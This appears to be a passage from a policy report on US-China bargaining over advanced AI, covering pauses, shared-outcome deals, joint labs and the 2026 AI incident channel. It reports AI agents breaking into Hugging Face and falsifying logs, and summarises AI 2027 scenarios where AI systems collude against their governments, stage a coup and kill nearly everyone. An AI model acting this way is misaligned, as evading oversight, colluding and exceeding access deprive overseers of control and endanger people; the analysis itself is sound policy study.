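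### Proposals for a pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but it has little bearing on a joint halt. Aschenbrenner has dismissed a joint halt too, calling an international safety treaty "fanciful".

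A conditional treaty would require less of governments at the start. A 2025 commentary in the South China Morning Post proposed that Trump and Xi agree to limits that would apply only when models came close to posing a global threat. A network of national safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge when that happened, and control over computing power would force companies to cooperate. Governments that disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive could all sign, because those that think it is far off would not expect to give up anything soon. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

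But the institutes would have to recognise the danger before a company created it, and Barnett (2026) argues in the MIRI paper *The Closing Window* that nobody can yet do this reliably. He prefers a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models, so they would give up less during the pause.

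### How governments could lose the chance to stop

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they became frightened of it later. They would need to act before anyone trained a dangerous model, because training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips are enough to run the model afterward. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

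Better methods also weaken any limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. After five years at the slow rate, about 400 chips could train it in the same time. At the fast rate, fewer than 30 would be enough after two years. Governments can't make researchers forget what they have learned, so Barnett classes this loss as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks recovering chips that had spread to many countries would be difficult but not impossible.

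He thinks several political obstacles are easier to undo. Governments that refuse inspections today might accept them once they understood the danger, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear weapons. AI companies might also lose influence. But political change could come too late. The event most likely to frighten governments is the appearance of a dangerous model, and by then control over training, which is the easier form of control, would already have failed.

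Barnett therefore recommends modest steps that governments could take now without deciding to pause, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China. His advice to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection is harder to reconcile with diplomacy, because to Beijing it would look like the American controls that Xi already objects to. The South China Morning Post proposal would replace those controls with common rules after a deal. Until then, restricting equipment to keep a joint pause possible would also give China a reason to build its own chips outside other countries' control.

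## The view that powers can agree early to share the outcome

A pause delays advanced AI but leaves open who will own it. Some researchers think the rivals should agree to share it now, while none of them knows who would win. Such an agreement resembles insurance. Two neighbours are both safer if each promises to help rebuild the other's house after a fire, but once one house has burned down, the owner of the other has no reason to make that promise.

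Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a detailed case for such a deal between the United States and China, arguing that each would do better to promise the other a share of the future than to gamble on winning all of it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

### What a guaranteed share is worth

In Forethought's example, two powers each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1, and each is equally likely to win. The gamble gives each power about 5,000 units on average, the same as an even split, so the two options may look equally good.

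An even split is better than an even chance of winning everything for a government that cares more about its first units of resources than its last ones. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, so an even chance of ending up with 1 unit or 10,000 is worth two of them, or 100 units for certain. An even split guarantees 5,000 units, which is 50 times as much.

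To a power with a chance p of winning, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) units. The power accepts the even split, worth 5,000, if p is no more than about 0.92. Its rival's chance is 1 − p, so the rival accepts if p is at least about 0.08. Outside that range some deal still suits both powers, but it has to favour the stronger one heavily.

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker power would accept | Units left to divide |
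|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Governments can still reach a bargain this valuable despite some overconfidence. Suppose each thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Each would insist on 3,981 units, and the two demands together would still be less than the 10,000 available. In Fearon's example, by contrast, no settlement was possible once both players felt sure of victory.

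How much each power gains depends on the assumptions. The first row below is Forethought's, and the others are arithmetic on its example.

| Assumption | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Two powers, logarithmic utility | 100 | 5,000 |
| Three equal powers | 21.5 | 3,333 |
| The loser keeps today's 10 units | 316 | 5,000 |
| Milder caution (utility is the square root of resources) | 2,550 | 5,000 |
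| Linear utility (every unit is worth the same) | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |

With three equal powers, sharing is even more attractive, because each has a two-in-three chance of losing. If utility is linear, sharing offers no gain. A government that mostly wants its own people to be safe and prosperous is probably closer to the top of the table. A government that wants to spread its values as widely as possible is closer to the bottom, since there is always more of the world to convert. Even that government might share if racing were dangerous in itself. If racing carried a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that left nothing for anyone, the gamble would be worth only about 4,250 units under linear utility.

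Forethought also assumes that both governments expect one side to win everything without a deal. Officials who doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage wouldn't think they were taking that gamble, so they would have little reason to accept a deal as insurance against losing.

### Why waiting reduces the gain

The powers have the most to divide above their minimum demands when the odds are even, and that amount shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. Suppose the odds are even today, but news next year will give one side or the other a 90 percent chance of winning. The powers can divide 9,800 units now, but only 6,016 if they wait until next year's news.

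Forethought argues that delay reduces the expected gain from any starting point, which gives even the weaker power a reason not to wait for better odds. If one power's chance is 80 percent today, there are 8,409 units to divide. If that chance is equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent next year, the amount will either rise to 9,353 or fall to 6,016, for an average of 7,685. The average is lower because the amount shrinks more when the odds become more lopsided than it grows when they become more even.

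The stronger power may still want to wait. If the two always divided this surplus equally, waiting in the last example would be worth 6,091 units to the stronger power, compared with 5,789 from a deal today. But waiting would be worth only 3,759 to the weaker one, so both would do better with an immediate split of 6,200 to 3,800. The weaker power can therefore offer the stronger one a larger share to sign early, though Fearon's warning about hard bargaining over long-lasting terms fully applies here.

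Timing is also a practical problem. Governments probably won't take the gamble seriously until AI is much more capable, and by then the odds may have changed a lot.

### How the powers might keep the promise

A power that is about to win everything no longer needs the agreement as insurance against losing. It can honor the agreement and keep 5,000 units, or break it and take 10,000. Sanctions or a bad reputation won't matter to a government that can dominate the rest of the world. Forethought accepts that this makes enforcement very hard, and it discusses several measures that the powers could combine to support the agreement.

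Under balanced growth, the two powers would expand at the same pace so that neither could ever take everything. If one grew too fast or took slightly more than its share, the other would retaliate on a similar scale. The deal would then be a repeated game like the one in the first section, so it would fail if a power could cheat in secret or win outright by cheating once. Forethought compares balanced growth to the SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces and relied on satellites and inspections.

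AI could make a balance of power harder to maintain. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write a well-known AI scenario described below, gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and America's grew by 150 percent a year while China's grew by 100 percent, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. Alexander's post explains *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and confine the fastest growth to special zones that both could monitor. Forethought worries that a power could still develop the decisive technology in secret. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find all but 1.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a hidden project using the rest would need more than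 a decade to become decisive. That estimate depends on inspection methods that a later section examines.

Negotiating in stages would limit what the powers have to decide at once. A first agreement might cover only the resources likely to matter within 20 years and commit the powers to negotiate again before it ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

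A fixed term weakens the insurance, however. If one power has become much stronger by the time of the review, it will demand better terms, and the weaker one will lose the protection it bargained for. Both know this, so they may start racing as the review approaches. The Antarctic signatories had less to fear because no discovery there was likely to give one of them control of the others.

A government could also use AI to bind itself. It might hand the decision to retaliate to a system that would punish cheating even when punishment no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" was a crude version, intended to make nuclear retaliation certain after a devastating attack. An AI system could also punish small violations lightly. This might help Fearon's gunslingers, since the system could punish the cheat even after the victim was dead, provided the cheat couldn't disable it first.

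The same method could bind a government to its own promises. Each power would install AI systems able to damage its own assets if it broke the deal, and let the other inspect them. But a rival would have to confirm that the systems would act against their owner and that the owner had no hidden way to switch them off. Checking this may be as hard as finding a secret AI project.

Alternatively, the powers could together build an enforcer, an impartial military run by AI and strong enough to deter either of them. The world has never had such a force, partly because any force able to restrain the great powers would be an irresistible target for capture. Forethought hopes the powers could jointly design the AI in charge so that nobody could tamper with it and both could easily verify its motives. At present, though, engineers can't reliably tell from a model's inner workings how it will behave.

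Finally, the two countries could merge some of their functions until neither could easily manage alone. The members of the European Union gradually combined their trade and competition policies, and many adopted a shared currency, partly to make war between them unthinkable. That took decades, even though those countries were much friendlier than the United States and China are now.

### Building the technology together

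In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose merging a top American AI laboratory with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the new laboratory so that it had the best researchers and the most computing power in the world.

Supporters of this view prefer sharing to disarmament because AI is useful for much more than war. Unlike giving up missiles, which frees money for things like hospitals, giving up advanced AI may also mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. AI is also easy to share, because copying a model costs almost nothing and doesn't take it away from anyone. A government that is behind can catch up at once if the leader hands over its best model. But the leader might hand over an inferior model and keep the best for itself.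 If both countries run the laboratory that builds the best model, neither has to rely on the other's word.

The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values, so the two governments would not have to agree on everything the systems should say. They would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a country whose rival ran 10,000 times as many copies of the same model would still be at that rival's mercy.

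An equal division would require the United States to give up much of the advantage that makes it likely to win, which its chip controls are meant to preserve. By Segal's figures, if it pooled its capacity with China's and took half, its share of the world's GPU performance would fall from 75 percent to 45. The laboratory would also protect its members only while it remained the best. A government could keep its most promising ideas at home and send weaker ones, so the proposal reduces the need for inspections but does not remove it.

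In a more centralised version, all the nuclear powers would move frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres, under inspections strict enough to show that no member was building its own system or stealing the shared one. The project would eventually create a superintelligence that aimed to satisfy all the member governments. The powers might set this up by negotiation, or after catching one country building a superintelligence in secret and forcing it to let them in.

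Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would leave each country with its own AI, so each could still defend itself if cooperation ended. In a single joint project, the members would have to decide what the system should do when their instructions conflict. If it acted only when all of them agreed, any one government could block any action. Under majority rule, a government that expected to be outvoted would have a reason to leave before the system was finished. Even a system that satisfied every government might not satisfy the people they govern.

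### Could AI end the commitment problem?

In a more ambitious version of this view, AI could solve the commitment problem altogether. People inside a country face the same problem when they sign a contract, but the state punishes those who break it. The American states created an enforcer over themselves when they gave a new federal government control of military force. Rival great powers have never trusted an institution enough to give it that control, but they might trust an AI that reliably followed a fixed set of rules.

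Political leaders wouldn't have to understand every detail of the settlement. By the time it became possible, AI would be running much of their armies and economies, and they might trust the same systems' assessment that a deal was better than war. The systems could share custody of one another's weights, or train a successor together. The powers could agree even if their goals were incompatible, because the enforcer could make the loser of a lottery like Powell's accept the result.

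Small agreements would then lead to larger ones. If all the powers accepted a settlement, each would rather put its weapons permanently out of reach than leave the balance open to challenge. The result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, reached by consent. It might never end, because its AI enforcer wouldn't age and would have no rivals left.

The argument is weakest during the transition, because AI that makes promises easier to enforce also makes power shift faster, and in Powell's model fast shifts cause commitments to fail. The argument works only if reliable enforcement arrives before one power can win outright, and nobody has shown that it will.

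*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, imagines a settlement of this kind. Diplomats first discuss and reject a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Neither country wants to look weak, and neither is convinced that the technical safeguards would expose cheating. Later, after both have built large robot armies, their AI systems negotiate a treaty.

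The two countries' AI systems together design a successor called Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, whatever later orders or retraining it receives. Factories produce chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by stopping halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on each side run the new system, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines in a civil war.

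AI 2027 gives the most concrete account of how a binding AI treaty might work, but in both of its endings AI systems betray at least one of the parties. In one ending, neither country's AI is loyal to its makers. The two systems write a treaty that protects their own interests, and their jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the American system is loyal but the Chinese one secretly betrays its government for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty is a decoy for the AIs' secret deal and uses the same enforcement mechanism. Two years later, the Chinese government falls to a coup planned by the AI systems, and the world ends up under a government that the United States clearly controls.

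Even this second ending may be too hopeful. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* says it contains "wildly optimistic miracles". In either case, inspectors could confirm that both countries had installed the agreed chips without learning whom the new system served.

### Objections to an early deal

One common objection is that governments would be deciding too soon. They don't yet know what future resources will be worth or what their successors will want, and they may be relying on advice from AI that they don't understand. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich.

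Forethought suggests safeguards such as a limit on how much anyone can commit early, and a clause that would cancel a deal if a trusted future AI judged it a mistake. It intends these mainly for deals between individuals, but a limit might suit governments too. Suppose the powers promise the loser only a tenth of the total, so the winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets 1,000. By the same logarithmic calculation, each power now values its prospects at 3,000 units instead of 100, an increase more than half as large as an even split would bring. The winner also gains less by cheating, 1,000 units instead of 5,000. A small promise may therefore be better than an even split, because it leaves most questions open and is easier to keep, though it still depends on the winner.

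Any settlement will also reflect the interests of whoever holds power when the parties make it. If AI systems obey a president or party secretary personally, a few leaders could divide the world between them and make the arrangement permanent. Forethought answers that one autocrat ruling everyone would be worse, because people would have no other system to compare theirs with or move to. That is a good reason to prefer two rulers to one, but it offers citizens little protection from either. Alexander describes a more limited role for AI in the 2040 proposal. Once researchers are certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments would give the systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, so that the systems could refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. People would still run day-to-day policy. This would make a coup harder, but leaders would first have to accept machines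 that could disobey them.

Other countries would have good reason to object if the United States and China divided the future between them. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the 2040 proposal is meant to spread power across more companies and countries. Yet Alexander describes the other governments as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He considers even this a courtesy, since he thinks no other country could do much with AI alone. A reader commenting on another AI Futures Project scenario asked why third countries would sign a treaty when they had reason to doubt its terms and enforcement.

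The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a partial answer, since many countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. The two leaders could also set aside a tenth of the 10,000 units for everyone else, and each would still get 4,500, or 45 times what the gamble is worth. But a country like Russia, which could sabotage the project, may want a vote as well as a share.

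It would also be reckless to stake everything on untested enforcers. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that several AI systems could fail disastrously to reach a bargain even if each is aligned with its owners, and that people can't safely leave the AIs to solve this themselves. He thinks developers are in a better position to coordinate beforehand. Defenders of AI-enforced deals reply that an enforcer only has to be better than war or permanent defeat. This is true of a fixed-term agreement that the powers can correct, but it is a weak defence of an irreversible one, where everyone could lose everything because of a single hidden flaw, as happens in the first ending of *AI 2027*.

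Fear could also lead to war before anyone signs an agreement, and Goldstein and Salib expect the country that is behind to have a strong reason to attack. Under Forethought's formula, a power with a 10 percent chance of winning values its position at only 2.5 units. Suppose that an attack had an even chance of restoring today's balance, with 10 units each, and otherwise left the attacker with 1. The attack would be worth about 3.2 units, more than waiting. But a guaranteed 1 percent of the future would be worth 100 units, far more than either.

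The stronger power could therefore secure peace by giving up very little, if the weaker one believed its promise. The weaker power might not believe it, because a government close to victory could offer a generous share just to gain the few months it needed to finish. Inspections can take longer than that to begin. The first foreign inspections of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme came two years after a defector revealed it.

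## The view that narrow agreements between rivals are enough

Some scholars think rivals could keep the peace with much smaller agreements than sharing superintelligence, which would require them to trust each other, or their machines, with almost everything. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave when they met at sea, even though they never agreed on how people should live. On this view, each power can build AI to suit its own priorities, as long as the powers cooperate where an accident or attack in one country could harm another.

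Scholars of international relations call this view institutionalist. They use "institution" to mean any lasting set of rules, meetings and expectations, with or without an office and staff. American and Chinese officials can agree to warn each other about an AI system that has broken into a hospital's computers even if they disagree about what a chatbot should say about Tiananmen Square.

Small promises are also easier to keep. Suppose two governments agree to report AI accidents to each other. Each gets 3 a period if both report and 2 if neither does. A government that receives reports but sends none gets 3.2, because it avoids some embarrassment. By the test from the first section, the promise holds if the discount factor is at least (3.2 − 3)/(3.2 − 2), or about 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the larger compromise. Hiding an accident is also very unlikely to give either government a decisive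 strategic advantage. But the agreement is worth only 1 a period more than having none, so a government that expected to win the AI race would give up very little to preserve it.

### How institutions help governments that distrust each other

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave this view its best-known defence in *After Hegemony* (1984). He wanted to explain why rich countries kept cooperating on trade, money and oil after American dominance had declined. He distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each government helps the others just by doing what it wants and nobody needs an agreement. Governments need to cooperate when their policies clash and each has to adjust. Disagreement over AI therefore does not prove that agreement is impossible.

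Keohane argued that institutions make these adjustments easier partly by supplying information. He borrowed the example of used-car buyers from economics. They can't tell good cars from bad, so they won't pay a fair price even for a good one. A government that can't tell whether its rival is careful with AI has a similar problem. If both sides report on the same subjects every few months, a careful government can more easily show that it is careful.

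Institutions also make bargaining easier. Officials who meet regularly know whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. They can trade a concession on one subject for one on another. Because governments expect to deal with each other again, a government that breaks a small promise damages its reputation and will find later agreements harder to get.

Keohane mostly studied countries that were allies, and he thought institutions were easier to maintain than to create. The United States and China are rivals with hardly any AI institutions to maintain. Reputation is also a weak restraint on a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that a state concerned about relative gains may refuse a deal that benefits both sides. Sharing a warning about an accident seems unlikely to raise this concern. Sharing a technique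 that makes AI safer might, because the technique may also make AI more powerful, and the country that is behind could gain more from it.

### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did.

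The United States and China would have only limited contact. Officials would tell each other about emerging threats and compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Independent experts would discuss less sensitive subjects. The United States has more experience with technical safety research, while China has more with regulation, including a system that requires companies to register and test their models. Some tests could teach a rival how to build a dangerous ability, so Sheehan would favour techniques that add far more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

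Sheehan also hopes that these meetings would make the race less dangerous. Officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume that it has none. They can't just take the rival's word, but a detailed discussion often shows whether its experts have thought seriously about a risk. In Armstrong's model, information about rivals' capabilities made a race more dangerous, but Sheehan wants governments to exchange information about precautions, which could make it less dangerous. A convincing discussion might also persuade each side that the other would join a pause, though a bad one might make them doubt it.

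The proposal relies on each government doing enough on safety out of self-interest, which the teams in Armstrong's model often fail to do. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might not be enough, in which case governments would have to change course quickly.

Both Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reject bargains in which Washington would relax its export controls on chips in return for stricter safety measures in China. Sheehan argues that safety requires continual effort, which a government won't make if it is only doing its rival a favour. Such a bargain would also create a commitment problem, because the United States couldn't take back chips it had delivered, while China could stop its safety work at any time. Singer also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

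But this position gives up one of the advantages Keohane saw in institutions, the chance to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. If American officials won't discuss chips, safety alone has to make the talks worth China's time. Singer thinks it now does. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

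### Which research rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted to avoid accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues cite this case in their 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They also note that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, although their governments have cooperated much less.

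Bucknall and colleagues consider how joint research could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, or help a lagging country catch up. It could expose secrets, such as the weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure that researchers study to estimate the danger from AI cyberattacks. A partner could also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. These risks vary across four areas of research.

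| Area | Attraction for rivals | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and often do nothing to improve the AI | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and a hidden backdoor could let a partner fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Experts write down good practice that both sides already know | Governments may promote standards that favour their own companies |
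| Shared infrastructure | Countries pool costs and can build on each other's research | A partner could use the computing power or software to build stronger or harmful AI |
| Evaluations | Each country can use the other's test results | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also help a rival improve its models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas, but they don't advise against work on the other two. Singer, a co-author, would nonetheless start with evaluations, because both countries' tests are still rudimentary. He would keep the most sensitive parts out of the talks, such as specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger and the methods each side uses to prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

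Verification research would also be useful for larger agreements. Rivals that develop an inspection method together are more likely to trust it, and they can do the research before either has agreed to any inspections.

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that both governments want AI capabilities that would threaten them in a rival's hands, such as finding unknown security holes, persuading people to become spies or disrupting an enemy's AI. Neither is likely to give these up, so careful choice of research topics can't remove this limit on cooperation. Narrow cooperation should therefore work best against dangers that neither government hopes to exploit, such as systems that escape everyone's control.

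### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese presidents first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023. The two governments then held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Singer says the talks achieved little because the two sides expected different conversations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in principle that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no means of checking compliance.

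Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that before their next summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government that expects this reaction may hesitate to propose talks.

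In September, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and promises another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one refers to AI and promises it "in" November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

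The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange separately or this conversation replaced it. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

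The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails, the two of us" the next day, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He didn't explain what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. His phrase suggests he could accept them, even after denouncing "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, because the two governments would set the rules for themselves.

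The most specific result was a promise about military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans would take part in any military decision made by AI. In the other, no "major military operation" would begin without human involvement. The second is much weaker, because it could allow a drone to choose and attack a single target on its own.

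VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that by late November neither government had explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike might meet the wording of the promise but have little control.

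Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen. WGCU reported that this meeting produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks, so Russia remains outside the understandings on AI. At the end of November, the guardrails had been promised but were not yet in place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

Incidents in 2026 showed why the US and Chinese governments might need a communication channel. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to VOA, the agents ran on OpenAI's models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents had entered a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing might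 have thought the United States was attacking.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the two governments announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's computers in Chengdu. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that this kind of unauthorised access would be a likely reason to use the channel. But the American government can't warn anyone until it knows about the problem, so he thinks both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

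The government would then decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital. If the governments waited for such harm, the warning would come after the hospital had stopped working, whereas a warning about the break-in might give its staff time to disconnect the computers. But a very low threshold would fill the channel with reports of minor faults. The governments could partly solve this by setting a lower threshold for targets whose failure would be most dangerous, such as hospitals, power grids and nuclear forces.

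The rivals would also need a common definition of an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues recommend as a foundation for compatible systems. Existing public databases rely on news reports, so they miss accidents that companies keep quiet.

Someone at each end of the channel has to understand the message. Triolo expects this to require technical staff, who could work at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff who could handle the hospital case wouldn't have the authority to decide whether to put missile crews on alert.

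A useful warning would identify the computers the agent entered, the time of the break-in, and whether the company had stopped it. It wouldn't need to explain how the company built the agent. But Chinese engineers might have to know how the agent got in before they could remove it, and that information could reveal an American method of attack. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the governments protect sensitive information. In the earlier example, if reports revealed secrets, raising the value of silence from 3.2 to 5, the required discount factor would rise from 0.17 to 0.67.

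China would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. A government that had attacked deliberately could call and claim it was an accident, which is Fearon's problem of private information again. Even an honest government might not know what had happened, since an agent can falsify its logs, as the agents at Hugging Face did. An American claim would be more credible if the company shut down the agent at once and kept records that the agent couldn't alter.

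### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range and sometimes pretended to attack. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to stay clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions, and it barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés in Moscow and Washington and met every year to review the agreement.

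Under the agreement, both navies could still build as many ships as they liked and continue their wider rivalry. The governments signed it about two weeks after the United States began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Serious incidents became less common, and the navies kept meeting through the tensions of the early 1980s. This is good evidence that rivals can reduce a shared danger without settling what divides them.

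AI accidents are harder to manage this way than collisions at sea. When two ships collide, both captains know it happened and which country the other ship belongs to. An AI agent has no flag to show which country it came from, and its victims may not notice it for weeks. A navy can also order its captains to keep their distance, but most American AI agents belong to private companies, which may not be able to control them reliably.

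The naval agreement also prohibited certain actions by crews, whereas the AI channel would mainly carry reports of incidents that had already happened. To prevent accidents, the governments would have to add rules of conduct. For example, they could require companies to keep agents off the open internet during dangerous tests, and promise not to use AI to probe each other's nuclear command systems. Such rules would still allow each country to build whatever AI it wanted.

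A communication channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The yearly naval meetings gave American and Soviet officers that habit, and regular sessions of the AI dialogue could do the same for American and Chinese officials.

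### Can cooperation survive the chip dispute?

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to AI chips. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies getting around existing controls by using data centres there. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

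China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. An obvious option was to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban's suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to the same newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would all test the two leaders' goodwill.

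Institutionalists can take some encouragement from this episode. Xi still met Trump, and China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI without mentioning the chips. The two governments kept the subjects separate, as Sheehan and Singer recommend. The mining of North Vietnam's harbours, a far greater provocation, didn't prevent the naval agreement.

But chip controls are harder to separate from AI safety than the Vietnam War was from collisions at sea. The controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, so Chinese officials may suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose. Bessent gave them some reason to think so when he told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

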